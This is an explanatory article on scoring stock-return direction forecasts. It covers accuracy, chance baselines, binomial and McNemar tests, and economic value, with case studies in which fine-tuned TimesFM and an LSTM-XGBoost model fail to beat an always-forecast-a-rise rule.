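# Scoring forecasts of stock-return direction: accuracy, chance baselines, binomial tests and economic value

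## How forecasts of return direction are scored on held-out data

Forecasting the direction of a stock's return means predicting which of a few categories the return will fall into, rather than its exact size. The simplest version has two categories, up and down. Other versions rank all the stocks in a market by return and require the forecaster to place each one in the right tenth of the ranking. Each forecast is either right or wrong, but the percentage that are right means little by itself. Always predicting a rise requires no skill, yet it will be right more than half the time in a rising market. A skilled forecaster can still lose money if the wrong forecasts fall on the largest moves. Researchers therefore compare the percentage with what an uninformed rule would score, test whether luck could explain the difference, and separately calculate what the forecasts would have earned.

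### Returns, classes and held-out data

A return is the gain or loss on an investment over some period, as a share of its value at the start. A stock that closes at $100 on Monday and $101 on Tuesday, and pays a dividend of 50 cents in between, has a one-day return of 1.5 percent. With S for the price and D for the dividend,

$$r_t = \frac{S_t + D_t - S_{t-1}}{S_{t-1}}.$$

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), a large comparison of neural networks on daily stock data, forecasts the excess return, which is the return minus the risk-free rate (the interest on a safe loan). This slightly shifts the line between up and down, so a stock that gains less than the interest rate has a positive return but a negative excess return.

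A return class is a category that a future return can fall into, and a classifier is a rule or model that assigns a case to a class using information available beforehand. The choice of class boundaries affects the score. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) counts an unchanged exchange rate as down. *Opening-Price Shortcut in Stock Prediction* (2026) drops every stock-day on which the closing price moved by less than 0.3 percent. This gives cleaner labels, but the resulting accuracy describes only days with larger moves, and nobody knows in the morning which days those will be.

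A flexible enough model can memorise the data used to build it, including chance patterns, so its accuracy on that data is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data. A forecaster's score should therefore come from held-out, or out-of-sample, data, which are observations that played no part in building or selecting the model. The order of the observations in time also matters for returns. If a researcher shuffles the days and holds out a random fifth, the model trains on days that come after the ones it has to forecast.

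Walk-forward testing keeps the data in time order. The researcher trains the model on the past, scores it on the period that follows, then moves the dividing line forward and repeats. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (Chen, 2026) does this one day at a time for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For each of the last 800 trading days up to March 2024, Chen trained on every earlier day and forecast whether the price would close above the previous day's close. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* moves forward a year at a time over 34 years of returns.

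Information from the test period can reach a model even when the data are split by date. Models usually need their inputs on a common scale, and computing that scale from the whole sample puts some of that information into the training data. *Opening-Price Shortcut in Stock Prediction* avoids this by computing the scale from the training period alone. Choosing the best of many models by their test scores also means the test data are no longer held out, which is why Chen fixed the model settings beforehand. A newer problem is that the public versions of large pre-trained models may have trained on data from the test years. Partly for that reason, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* also trains models from scratch on past returns only.

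Accuracy also depends on when the forecast is made. One of Chen's models, a logistic regression, predicted the direction correctly on 71.09 percent of days, far above most figures in this field. But Chen made each forecast after the market had opened, when the overnight part of the close-to-close move had already happened. Predicting the same move the evening before would be harder.

### Reading a confusion matrix

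A confusion matrix is a table that counts forecasts by predicted class and true class. The results in Birbeck and Cliff (2018), *Using Stock Prices as Ground Truth in Sentiment Analysis*, provide a small real example. They trained a classifier on Twitter messages about individual companies, labelling each message by whether the company's stock rose or fell over the next hour. In January 2017, a month they had held out, their program bought or sold shares of Apple, Tesla, Twitter and Facebook every hour and closed each position an hour later. Of its 468 trades, 253 were correct. Their counts of correct buy and sell orders determine the whole table, provided that no price ended an hour exactly where it began.

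| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast up (buy) | 98 | 64 | 162 |
| Forecast down (sell) | 151 | 155 | 306 |
| Total | 249 | 219 | 468 |

The R package caret puts the true classes in columns, as here, while the Python library scikit-learn puts them in rows.

Accuracy, also called the hit rate for up/down forecasts, is the share of forecasts that are correct. It is the sum of the confusion matrix's diagonal divided by the total, which here is (98 + 155)/468, or 54.1 percent.

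Recall is the share of cases in a class that the model assigned to that class. Prices rose in 249 cases and the model forecast 98 of them, so its recall for up was 39.4 percent. For down, recall was 155/219, or 70.8 percent. Precision, which is easily confused with recall, is the share of forecasts of a class that turn out right. For the buy orders it was 98/162, or 60.5 percent. Birbeck and Cliff computed recall for both classes to catch models that mostly issue one kind of forecast. Another method in their study scored messages with a general-purpose dictionary of positive and negative words. Buys made up 99 percent of its trades, and it made money only because prices happened to rise that month.

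Balanced accuracy, for one class against the rest, is the average of the share of true members and the share of true non-members that the model labels correctly. For the table above it is (39.4 + 70.8)/2, or 55.1 percent. A rule that ignores the individual case has an expected score of 50 percent. If it predicts up with a fixed probability s, it correctly labels on average a share s of the rises and a share 1 − s of the falls, and these average to one half for any s. With three or more classes, the term has two meanings. caret's *Create a confusion matrix* describes a separate figure for each class against all the others, each with a chance level of one half. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* describes a single figure, the average of the recalls of all K classes, with a chance level of 1/K.

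Cohen's kappa is accuracy above the agreement expected by chance, as a share of the most that could be gained:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected from issuing the same mix of forecasts at random. The trading program forecast up 34.6 percent of the time, and prices rose 53.2 percent of the time. Random matching would therefore produce a correct up forecast in 18.4 percent of cases and a correct down forecast in 30.6 percent, so p_e is 49.0 percent. Kappa is (54.1 − 49.0)/(100 − 49.0), or about 0.10, which means the program achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over random matching. According to scikit-learn's documentation, kappa is designed for comparing two human annotators, not for comparing a classifier with the truth.

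Accuracy, kappa and balanced accuracy can give very different impressions of the same classifier. caret's *Measuring Performance* gives an example with 1,000 simulated cases, 804 of them in one class. The classifier's accuracy is 84.6 percent, only about four points higher than a rule that always predicts the larger class. But its kappa is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 87.9 percent, because it identifies 93 percent of the cases in the smaller class.

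### Chance baselines

A chance baseline is the accuracy of a rule that uses no information about the individual case. There are several such rules, and their accuracies differ when the classes are unequal in size.

Uniform guessing picks each of K classes with equal probability and is right 1/K of the time on average, whatever the class frequencies. Proportional guessing picks each class as often as it occurs. If class k makes up a share p_k of the cases, the guess and the true class are both k with probability p_k², so the expected accuracy is Σp_k². The no-information rate is the accuracy of always picking the most common class, which equals the largest p_k. The expected accuracy of proportional guessing never exceeds this rate, because Σp_k² is a weighted average of the class shares and so cannot be larger than the largest share. When all classes are the same size, all three rules have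 an expected accuracy of 1/K.

Schlottmann (1989), in *A BASIC program for classification analysis*, gives made-up numbers for 314 diagnostic cases in three unequal classes. The arithmetic is the same if the cases are months in which prices fell (30), stayed flat (75) or rose (209). The classifier classifies 200 correctly, or 63.7 percent.

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 1/3 | 33.3% |
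| Proportional guessing | (30/314)² + (75/314)² + (209/314)² | 50.9% |
| Always the most common class | 209/314 | 66.6% |
| The classifier | 200/314 | 63.7% |

Schlottmann's classifier is almost twice as accurate as uniform guessing but less accurate than always predicting the largest class. Schlottmann, following the statistician Carl Huberty, recommends proportional guessing as the benchmark when the classes are nearly equal and the largest-class rule when they are very unequal. For return forecasts, the no-information rate, which is the accuracy of the largest-class rule, is usually the right benchmark because an investor can follow that rule without a model. A classifier that doesn't beat this rate may still be informative, because it can identify rare cases that the rule misses. Schlottmann's finds 20 of the 30 rare cases, while the largest-class rule finds none.

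The persistence rule predicts that the next class will be the same as the current one. Its accuracy depends on the order of the classes as well as their frequencies. If the 314 months came in random order, persistence would match proportional guessing, at about 50.9 percent. If all the falls came first, then all the flat months, then all the gains, it would be right 311 times out of 313. Over Chen's 800 days, always predicting a rise was right 52.57 percent of the time, repeating the previous day's direction 50.25 percent, and random guessing 49.94 percent. Squaring and adding the shares of up and down days gives 50.1 percent, so persistence did about as well on daily SPY returns as it would if the days were in random order.

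The no-information rate grows with the forecasting horizon when a market drifts upward. In *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026), a model with 97.6 percent accuracy at one year did no better than always forecasting a gain. The rate can also depend on whether the most common class is chosen from the training data or the test data. The caret package uses the largest class in the data it receives, so on a test set it chooses with hindsight. Bicego and Mensi (2023), in *Null/No Information Rate (NIR)*, choose the class from the training data, as an investor would have had to, and then count how often it occurs in the test data.

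Across all 468 Twitter trades, the program was right 54.1 percent of the time, barely above the no-information rate of 53.2 percent (249/468), the score from always buying. The two strategies differ only on the 306 trades where the program sold. Selling was right on 155 of those, and buying would have been right on 151. The program does worse against a baseline set separately for each stock. Apple fell in 64 of its 120 hours, and the other three stocks rose more often than they fell, so a rule that predicted the more common direction for each stock would have been right 257 times, four more than the program. That rule requires hindsight, though, because nobody knew on 1 January that Apple would fall in most of its trading hours, in a month when its price rose overall.

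### The binomial test

A forecaster who beats the baseline by a little may have been lucky. The binomial test measures how often luck alone would do as well. It treats each forecast as a draw that comes out right with probability p, the chance rate, and assumes that one result has no bearing on another. A particular sequence of m forecasts with k right and m − k wrong then has probability p^k(1 − p)^(m−k). The number of sequences with k right is the binomial coefficient, "m choose k". Multiplying the two gives the probability of exactly k correct forecasts, and adding up every outcome at least as good as the observed count t gives the one-sided p-value, in the form that Bicego and Mensi set out:

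$$p\text{-value} = \sum_{k=t}^{m} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}.$$

On ten of Chen's test days, the tree-based model XGBoost predicted that SPY would move by at least 2.5 percent, and it got the direction right on nine. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 11 have at least nine heads, so the p-value against a coin is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. At a cut-off of 3.5 percent, only three forecasts remain, all correct. Three coin tosses would all be correct one time in eight, so the 100 percent accuracy here is weaker evidence than the 90 percent.

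For the 468 Twitter trades, of which 253 were correct, the same sum with p = 0.50 gives a probability of 4.36 percent. This is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the program did significantly better than chance. Birbeck and Cliff report 3.57 percent, but that is the chance of 254 or more correct trades. It leaves out the 0.79 percent chance of exactly 253.

A small change in the baseline reverses the verdict on the same forecasts. The p-value is about 0.20 against a chance rate of 0.52, which is close to the share of days on which SPY rose in Chen's sample. It is about 0.37 against a rate of 0.532, the share of hours in which these four stocks rose.

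Long sums are tedious, and a normal curve gives nearly the same answer. Each forecast contributes an average of p correct calls with variance p(1 − p). For independent forecasts variances add, so the number correct has mean mp and standard deviation √(mp(1 − p)), and for large m its distribution is close to normal. Subtracting half a unit allows for the fact that counts come in whole numbers:

$$z = \frac{t - 0.5 - mp}{\sqrt{mp(1-p)}}.$$

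With 468 trades and p = 0.50, the expected count is 234 and the standard deviation is 10.8. The observed count exceeds the mean by 18.5 after a half-unit correction, so z = 18.5/10.8 = 1.71, which a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.044. Bicego and Mensi repeat a textbook rule that the normal approximation is acceptable once mp(1 − p) reaches 5, where m is the number of trades; here it is 117. Schlottmann uses the same statistic without the half-unit correction. For the 200 correct forecasts out of 314, z is 4.53 against proportional guessing, which is very strong evidence of skill, but −1.08 against always forecasting the largest class, which is no evidence of skill.

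A p-value of 0.044 means that forecasters with no skill, each right half the time on average, would match or beat the observed accuracy in 4.4 percent of trials. Bicego and Mensi describe the p-value as the probability that the improvement is due to chance, which is a common mistake. The calculation assumes that chance is the whole explanation, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true.

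The binomial test assumes that the chance rate is fixed and known and that forecasts are independent. Neither assumption fits returns well. The chance rate moves with the market, as *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (2026) found for a chart pattern in Nasdaq-100 futures. The pattern's sell signal was right 59.0 percent of the time in 2022, when the market was falling, and only 30 to 37 percent of the time in the rising years from 2023 to 2025. Tested against a fixed chance rate of 0.50, the signal would appear better than chance in 2022 and worse than chance afterwards. The test is misleading if it uses the wrong average chance rate. If the average is right, variation from case to case is harmless and makes the number of lucky hits slightly less variable than the formula implies.

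Forecasts are not independent when their outcomes are correlated, as is likely for hourly trades in four technology stocks, and the effective number of forecasts is then smaller than the count. A result can also look significant because the test period happened to be a lucky one. Birbeck and Cliff could have taken their test month from about four periods, and when they allowed for the possibility of having picked a lucky one, the probability of getting their result by chance rose from 3.57 percent to 15.2 percent. They then also ran the program on Apple for December 2016, and it made a profit of 3.86 percent.

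### How many forecasts a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. When power is low, the result will usually be nonsignificant even if the forecaster has skill, so a nonsignificant result is informative only when power is high.

The sample that a one-sided test needs depends on the chance rate p₀, the forecaster's true accuracy p₁ and the gap δ between them. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula for factory defects, and it carries over directly. Let σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) be the standard deviations of a single forecast at the two accuracies. Let u be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the significance level, and v the value that it exceeds with a probability of one minus the power. The number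 of forecasts must then satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{(u\,\sigma_0 + v\,\sigma_1)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, u is 1.645 and v is 0.842. To distinguish a forecaster who is right 52 percent of the time from a coin flip, the sum in brackets is 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.4996, or 1.243. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 3,860 forecasts, and a small correction for whole numbers raises that to 3,910. Distinguishing 55 percent from 50 percent needs about 620 forecasts, or 640 with the correction. The required number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap in accuracy, so a gap two and a half times as wide needs about a sixth as many forecasts.

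Collecting 3,900 independent forecasts at one per trading day takes more than fifteen years. The number required depends mainly on the gap between accuracy and the baseline, so a forecaster who is right 54 percent of the time needs nearly as many forecasts to be distinguished from a 52 percent baseline.

The 468 Twitter trades were far too few to reliably detect an edge of that size. At least 253 had to be correct to be significantly better than a coin toss, so a program with a true accuracy of 52 percent would pass the test only about one time in five, and one with a true accuracy of 55 percent about two times in three. With very large samples, the test can detect edges so small that they may be worth nothing to an investor. About 1.5 million independent forecasts give it 80 percent power to distinguish 50.1 percent accuracy from 50 percent.

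### From forecasts to a portfolio

A common way to measure the economic value of forecasts is to form a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks forecast to do best and sells short those forecast to do worst. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026), for instance, the portfolio's monthly return is the average return of the top fifth of stocks minus that of the bottom fifth.

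Transaction costs are an investor's losses from commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the trades on the price. They matter most for portfolios that change quickly. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) reports that a round-trip cost of 7.4 basis points (0.074 percent) was enough to wipe out the average return of a portfolio that replaced 24 percent of its holdings each day.

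The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If that average is 1 percent a month and the standard deviation is 4 percent, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.25. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual ratio of 0.87, assuming monthly returns are independent. A Sharpe ratio is therefore ambiguous unless its period is stated.

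A trading program can be wrong more often than right and still make money. Over one month, Birbeck and Cliff's program was right on only 58 of its 120 trades in Twitter stock but gained 1.0 percent before costs, because its correct trades earned more than its wrong ones lost. Estimated trading costs of 0.96 percent would have taken nearly all of that gain.

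## A stock forecaster that seemed 80 percent accurate

TimesFM is a forecasting model that Google trained on a large collection of time series, including search trends and Wikipedia page views, so that it could extend a series it had never seen. The first version had 200 million parameters and learned from 100 billion data points. One project fine-tuned TimesFM by continuing its training on stock prices. The project used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. The adapted model seemed to forecast the direction of stock prices correctly about 80 percent of the time. In July 2026 the project published a re-examination of that figure, which found that the model did worse than always forecasting a rise.

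### What 45 windows can show

The 80 percent figure came from about 45 test windows. In each one, the model received past prices and forecast whether the price would be higher or lower 128 trading days (about six months) later. Eighty percent of 45 is 36 correct forecasts. Under the binomial test, the probability of getting at least 36 right by tossing a coin is about 1 in 30,000, which looks like overwhelming evidence of skill.

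The right baseline for the forecaster's 36 correct calls out of 45 is a rule that always forecasts a rise, not a coin toss, because stocks rise much more often than they fall over six months. When the July 2026 study recreated the conditions of the original test, prices rose in 70.4 percent of cases. A rule with that accuracy would get at least 36 of 45 forecasts right about one time in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for the forecaster's accuracy runs from 66 to 89 percent, which includes 70.4 percent. Both calculations assume that the 45 windows are independent. If they overlapped or came from stocks that moved together, the evidence is even weaker.

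The accuracy was also suspiciously high. If returns had no upward drift and forecasts and returns followed a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the forecast would have the right sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 80 percent would then require a correlation of 0.81, so the forecasts would explain about 65 percent of the variance of returns. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) reports that the published share of variance explained for daily stock returns is typically below 1 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.1 and an accuracy of at most about 53 percent. Six-month returns may be more predictable than daily ones, but a share near 65 percent would be extraordinary.

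### The re-examination

The July 2026 study compares each model with an always-up rule, which forecasts a rise every time. A model's excess accuracy is its accuracy minus the rule's accuracy on the same cases. Anyone could have adopted the rule in advance because stocks have risen over the long run.

The study uses walk-forward testing, with a training history that grows at each step. It also tests the model on stocks excluded entirely from training, sampled group by group so that they resemble the rest. This shows whether the model learned anything beyond patterns specific to the companies it trained on. The split by date is still necessary, because a model trained on other stocks from the same months has already learned whether the market as a whole was rising.

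The study compared the fine-tuned model with the always-up rule, TimesFM without fine-tuning (zero-shot), the persistence rule, and a first-order autoregression, which forecasts each return as a constant plus a fixed multiple of the previous return. It also included a random-walk forecast, which assumes that the price will not change. This forecast has no direction, so it serves as a benchmark for the size of the errors. The study ran the same procedure on stocks in the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 and the broader S&P 500, using a saved copy of the price data so that others can reproduce the numbers.

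| Test, 128 trading days ahead | Always-up rule | Fine-tuned TimesFM | Excess accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, recreated | 70.4% | 62.6% | −7.8 points |
| Main S&P 500 benchmark | 65.8% | 64.1% | −1.7 points |

The model's accuracy was far above 50 percent in both tests, but forecasting a rise every time would have been more accurate in both. The study also found no directional skill beyond this always-up rule at shorter horizons on either index.

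The study also trained a separate adapter for each sector of the economy to try to improve forecasts within that sector. These adapters made significantly larger errors than one adapter trained on all sectors together (p < 0.001 on held-out stocks at 128 days), possibly because each had less data to learn from.

Fine-tuning did significantly reduce the model's forecast errors compared with zero-shot TimesFM, but they were still no smaller than those of the naive forecasts. Other researchers have found much the same pattern with related models. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* measures errors by out-of-sample R², which is negative when a model's squared errors exceed those of a simple benchmark forecast. Fine-tuning a model called Chronos on US stocks, with five days of past returns as input, raised its R² from −46.9 to −17.0 percent, still far below zero. With 512 days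 of input, fine-tuning lowered R² slightly, from −1.4 to −1.9 percent.

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin tested TimesFM-2.5, a later version, without fine-tuning. They forecast the returns of five large US stocks up to 20 business days ahead and measured the average size of the errors. TimesFM-2.5 had the smallest errors of all the models on Apple and JPMorgan, but they could not show that it beat a forecast of zero return on either stock. They could show such an improvement for only two pairs of model and stock, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google.

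### Why rises are more common over longer horizons

The always-up rule scores better at longer horizons because drift accumulates faster than volatility. Let each day's return be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over h days the means add up to hμ. The variances add up to hσ², so the standard deviation is only σ√h. The probability that the total return is positive is therefore

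$$P(R_h > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{h}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{h}\right),$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. For a stock index with a drift of 8 percent a year and a volatility of 16 percent, the ratio μ/σ is 0.5 over a year of 252 trading days. The chance of a rise is then about 51 percent for a day, 64 percent for 128 days and 69 percent for a year. Nobody has to forecast anything to achieve these figures.

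Real market history follows the same pattern. Fama and French (2018), in *Volatility Lessons*, studied the market premium, the excess return of US stocks over one-month Treasury bills. They found that as the horizon grows, the distribution of premiums moves towards higher values faster than it spreads out. A CFA Institute summary of the paper gives an average monthly premium of 0.51 percent and a standard deviation of 4.42 percent for 1963 to 2016. In Fama and French's simulations, the premium was negative in 28.5 percent of three-year periods and 23.4 percent of five-year periods.

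The formula gives 24.4 and 18.6 percent from the same monthly figures. These results are too optimistic because the formula adds returns instead of compounding them. A gain of 10 percent followed by a loss of 10 percent leaves an investor down 1 percent, and compounding generally lowers the typical growth rate by about half the variance. Subtracting half the variance from the average monthly return gives 28.8 and 23.5 percent, very close to the simulations. The same correction lowers the 128-day figure in the index example from 64 to 62 percent.

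Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold showed that this link between drift and volatility can make the direction of returns predictable even when their average is not. Volatility is partly predictable because turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months, and if the average return is not zero, a change in volatility changes the probability of a rise. In the index example, with the same average return, the chance of a rise over 128 days is 68 percent when volatility is 12 percent a year but 59 percent when it is 24 percent.

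This kind of predictability does not improve accuracy. The probability of a rise varies between 59 and 68 percent, so a rise is always the best guess. A model with perfect knowledge of volatility would forecast a rise every time and have an excess accuracy of zero. Its knowledge would affect only the probabilities it assigns. To beat the always-up rule, a model has to identify cases in which a fall is more likely than a rise, which requires information about the average return or about some asymmetry in the distribution.

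Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, restate Christoffersen and Diebold's result and test for it in five daily US stock indices. They found that past volatility helped to predict the direction of large moves but not whether a return would be above or below zero. This is what the formula implies for daily data, where the ratio of drift to volatility is tiny. Doubling volatility from 12 to 24 percent a year changes the daily chance of a rise by less than one percentage point. Hong and Chung did find that the direction and size of past returns helped to predict the direction of future ones. They also distinguish whether the direction of a series is predictable at all from whether a particular model predicts it. The TimesFM result shows only whether one model predicts direction.

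### A baseline that is too easy to beat

An earlier attempt to fine-tune TimesFM on market prices shows how the choice of baseline can hide the effect of drift. Fu, Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *Financial Fine-tuning a Large Time Series Model*, continued training TimesFM on about 90 million data points from stocks, indices, currencies and cryptocurrencies. They tested it on data from 2023 onwards at horizons from 2 to 128 steps, and its accuracy exceeded both that of the original TimesFM and what they call the chance rate.

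Their chance rate is the accuracy of proportional guessing. In their example, where 53 percent of price changes are rises, that is 50.2 percent, compared with 53 percent for always forecasting a rise. The gap is wider in the recreated test of the July 2026 study, where prices rose in 70.4 percent of cases and proportional guessing would have been right 58.3 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model's accuracy of 62.6 percent is more than four points above proportional guessing but almost eight points below always forecasting a rise.

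Fu and colleagues report that their model did better at longer horizons, although most of its training data were hourly. That could be skill, but drift alone would produce the same pattern. In the index example, the always-up rule beats proportional guessing by about one point at one day and by ten points at 128 days.

Because accuracy can mislead when one class is larger, Fu and colleagues also reported the macro F1 score, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. In their example of a sample with 90 percent rises, always forecasting a rise is 90 percent accurate but has a macro F1 of only 0.474, because its F1 score for falls is zero. As a second precaution, they ran a market-neutral version of their simulated trading, in which they subtracted the average position each day. If the basic strategy sold one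 stock and bought two others in equal amounts, the neutral version sold twice as much of the first as it bought of each of the other two. The positions then summed to zero, so a general rise in the market could not produce the profit.

### Two tests for comparing directional forecasts

Excess accuracy is a difference between two percentages, and luck affects both. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, checks whether two forecasters who faced the same cases really differ in accuracy. It leaves out the cases that both got right or both got wrong, because they don't show which forecaster is better. Let b be the number of cases that only the first forecaster got right, and c the number that only the second got right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these b + c cases is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact two-sided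 p-value is twice the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts, in the same direction.

The test uses only the cases where one forecaster is right and the other is wrong, so it can have very little data even when the test set is large. With 5 such cases, the most one-sided result is 5 to 0, which has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the exact test cannot reject at the 5 percent level however much better one forecaster is. With 6 cases, it can reject only if all six favor the same forecaster, which gives a p-value of 0.031. The test therefore has very little power when there are only a handful of long-horizon windows.

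Some versions of the test are less strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 artificial scenarios. The exact test was too cautious. When there was no difference, it wrongly rejected in only 2 percent of cases on average, although the limit was 5 percent. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value and never exceeded the 5 percent limit. For a 5-to-0 split, the mid-p value is 0.031, so with counts this small, the choice between two reasonable versions of the test can decide whether a result is significant.

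Chen's comparison of two tree-based models on the closing price of SPY, the S&P 500 fund from the previous section, used more data. Random Forest was right on 61.20 percent of the days and XGBoost on 58.45 percent. The McNemar statistic was 3.150 and the p-value 0.076. These figures are consistent with the models disagreeing on 140 days, with Random Forest right on 81 of them and XGBoost on 59. The other 660 or so days did not affect the test, and the difference of 22 correct forecasts was not quite enough for significance at the 5 percent level.

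McNemar's test is simple when the baseline is the always-up rule, because the two forecasters differ only when the model forecasts a fall. The test is then whether significantly more than half of the model's down forecasts were correct. The Twitter trading program from the previous section sold 306 times and was right 155 times, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.86 and no sign of a difference from the always-up rule.

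Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a test of something else: whether forecasts and outcomes are related at all. It compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy expected if the model issued the same mix of up and down forecasts without any connection to what happened. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the Python programming language, gives the formula. Let p_y be the share of rises among the outcomes and p_z the share of up forecasts. Independence implies an accuracy of

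$$p_* = p_y p_z + (1-p_y)(1-p_z),$$

which is the same chance agreement that Cohen's kappa uses. The test statistic is the gap between the observed accuracy and p_*, divided by an estimate of its standard error, and for large samples it has a standard normal distribution if the forecasts carry no information. For two classes, the squared standard error with n forecasts is

$$\frac{4\,p_y(1-p_y)\,p_z(1-p_z)}{n}.$$

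Suppose a model forecasts a rise 90 percent of the time, in a market that rises 70 percent of the time. Independence implies an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent. A model that is right 68 percent of the time beats that figure and still loses to the always-up rule, which is right 70 percent of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, these percentages determine the whole confusion matrix:

| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
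|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast up | 640 | 260 | 900 |
| Forecast down | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The down forecasts contain real information. Prices fell after 40 percent of them, compared with 30 percent of all cases. But prices still rose after the other 60 percent, so each down forecast was more likely to be wrong than right, and the model would have been more accurate without them. The comparisons answer different questions about the same 1,000 forecasts:

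| Comparison | Question | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against 50% | Is the model right more often than a coin toss? | Yes, 68% against 50% |
| Pesaran–Timmermann test | Are the forecasts related to the outcomes? | Yes, 68% against 66%, p = 0.02 |
| Excess accuracy | Is the model right more often than a rule that always forecasts a rise? | No, 68% against 70% |
| McNemar's test against always-up | Could luck explain the difference from that rule? | Just about, 40 cases against 60, p = 0.06 |

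A researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned anything should use the Pesaran–Timmermann test. An investor choosing between the model and holding stocks should look first at excess accuracy, then at what the forecasts would earn after trading costs. The Pesaran–Timmermann test cannot score the always-up rule, because with no down forecasts the accuracy equals p_* exactly and the standard error is zero, so the statistic is zero divided by zero.

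The July 2026 study used McNemar's test for direction and the Diebold–Mariano test for the size of errors. The Diebold–Mariano test averages the difference between two models' errors across cases and divides by a standard error that can allow for correlation between neighbouring cases. It can detect a model that makes smaller errors without being right about direction more often, which was the only improvement from fine-tuning. Because the study ran many such tests, it also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold for significance to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

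### A second model that lost to always-up

*A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, from September 2026, found the same problem in a different kind of model. Its LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, condenses 60 days of market data into 64 numbers. XGBoost then uses those numbers and 14 standard technical indicators to forecast the returns of 14 large US companies. The test cases end in June 2016. The table compares the results with the share of rises that the drift formula gives for an index with 8 percent drift and 16 percent volatility.

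| Horizon (trading days) | Formula | Always-up rule | Hybrid model | Excess accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.0% | −2.9 points |
| 90 | 61.7% | 72.4% | 64.4% | −8.0 points |
| 252 | 69.1% | 91.2% | 84.9% | −6.3 points |
| 365 | 72.6% | 97.8% | 97.6% | −0.2 points |

The model's accuracy rises steeply with the horizon, but it is below the share of rises at every horizon. The model comes closest to the always-up rule at 365 days, where almost every return was positive. The share of rises is also far higher than the formula gives for an ordinary market. A share of 91.2 percent at one year would require a drift 1.35 times the volatility, compared with 0.5 times in the index example, so the test covers an unusually good period for these companies.

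The LSTM on its own was right 40.1 percent of the time at 30 days, which the study describes as below random chance. Since 59.9 percent of the returns were positive, 40.1 percent is exactly the score of a rule that always forecasts a fall. For 12 of the 14 companies, the accuracies of the LSTM and XGBoost add up to exactly 100 percent, as they would if one model always forecast a fall and the other always a rise. The nineteen-point gap between the two models, which the study attributes to the value of technical indicators, may therefore not reflect any ability to predict the market.

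As the study points out, these percentages are less certain than you would expect from the number of test cases, because the return periods overlap. Two 365-day returns that start a day apart share 364 days. The test set is the last 15 percent of a sample that began in January 2010, so each company's forecasts start within roughly one year of each other, and all of its 365-day returns in the test overlap. Each company therefore provides close to one independent observation at that horizon, even though it has a couple of hundred test cases.

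### Limits of the TimesFM study

The July 2026 study used only companies that belong to the two indices today. It therefore left out companies that shrank or failed and then left the index, whose prices were the most likely to fall. This probably raised the share of rises in the sample. An always-up rule would have done less well for an investor who bought the stocks in the index at the time. By the formula, a stock with 30 percent volatility and 8 percent drift would rise in only about 58 percent of 128-day periods, compared with 65.8 percent in the S&P 500 benchmark. A strong market could also explain part of the difference.

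The study also trained its models with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Without runs using other seeds, nobody can tell how much of the 1.7-point shortfall on the S&P 500 comes from those choices. A change of seed is less likely to erase the 7.8-point gap in the recreated test.

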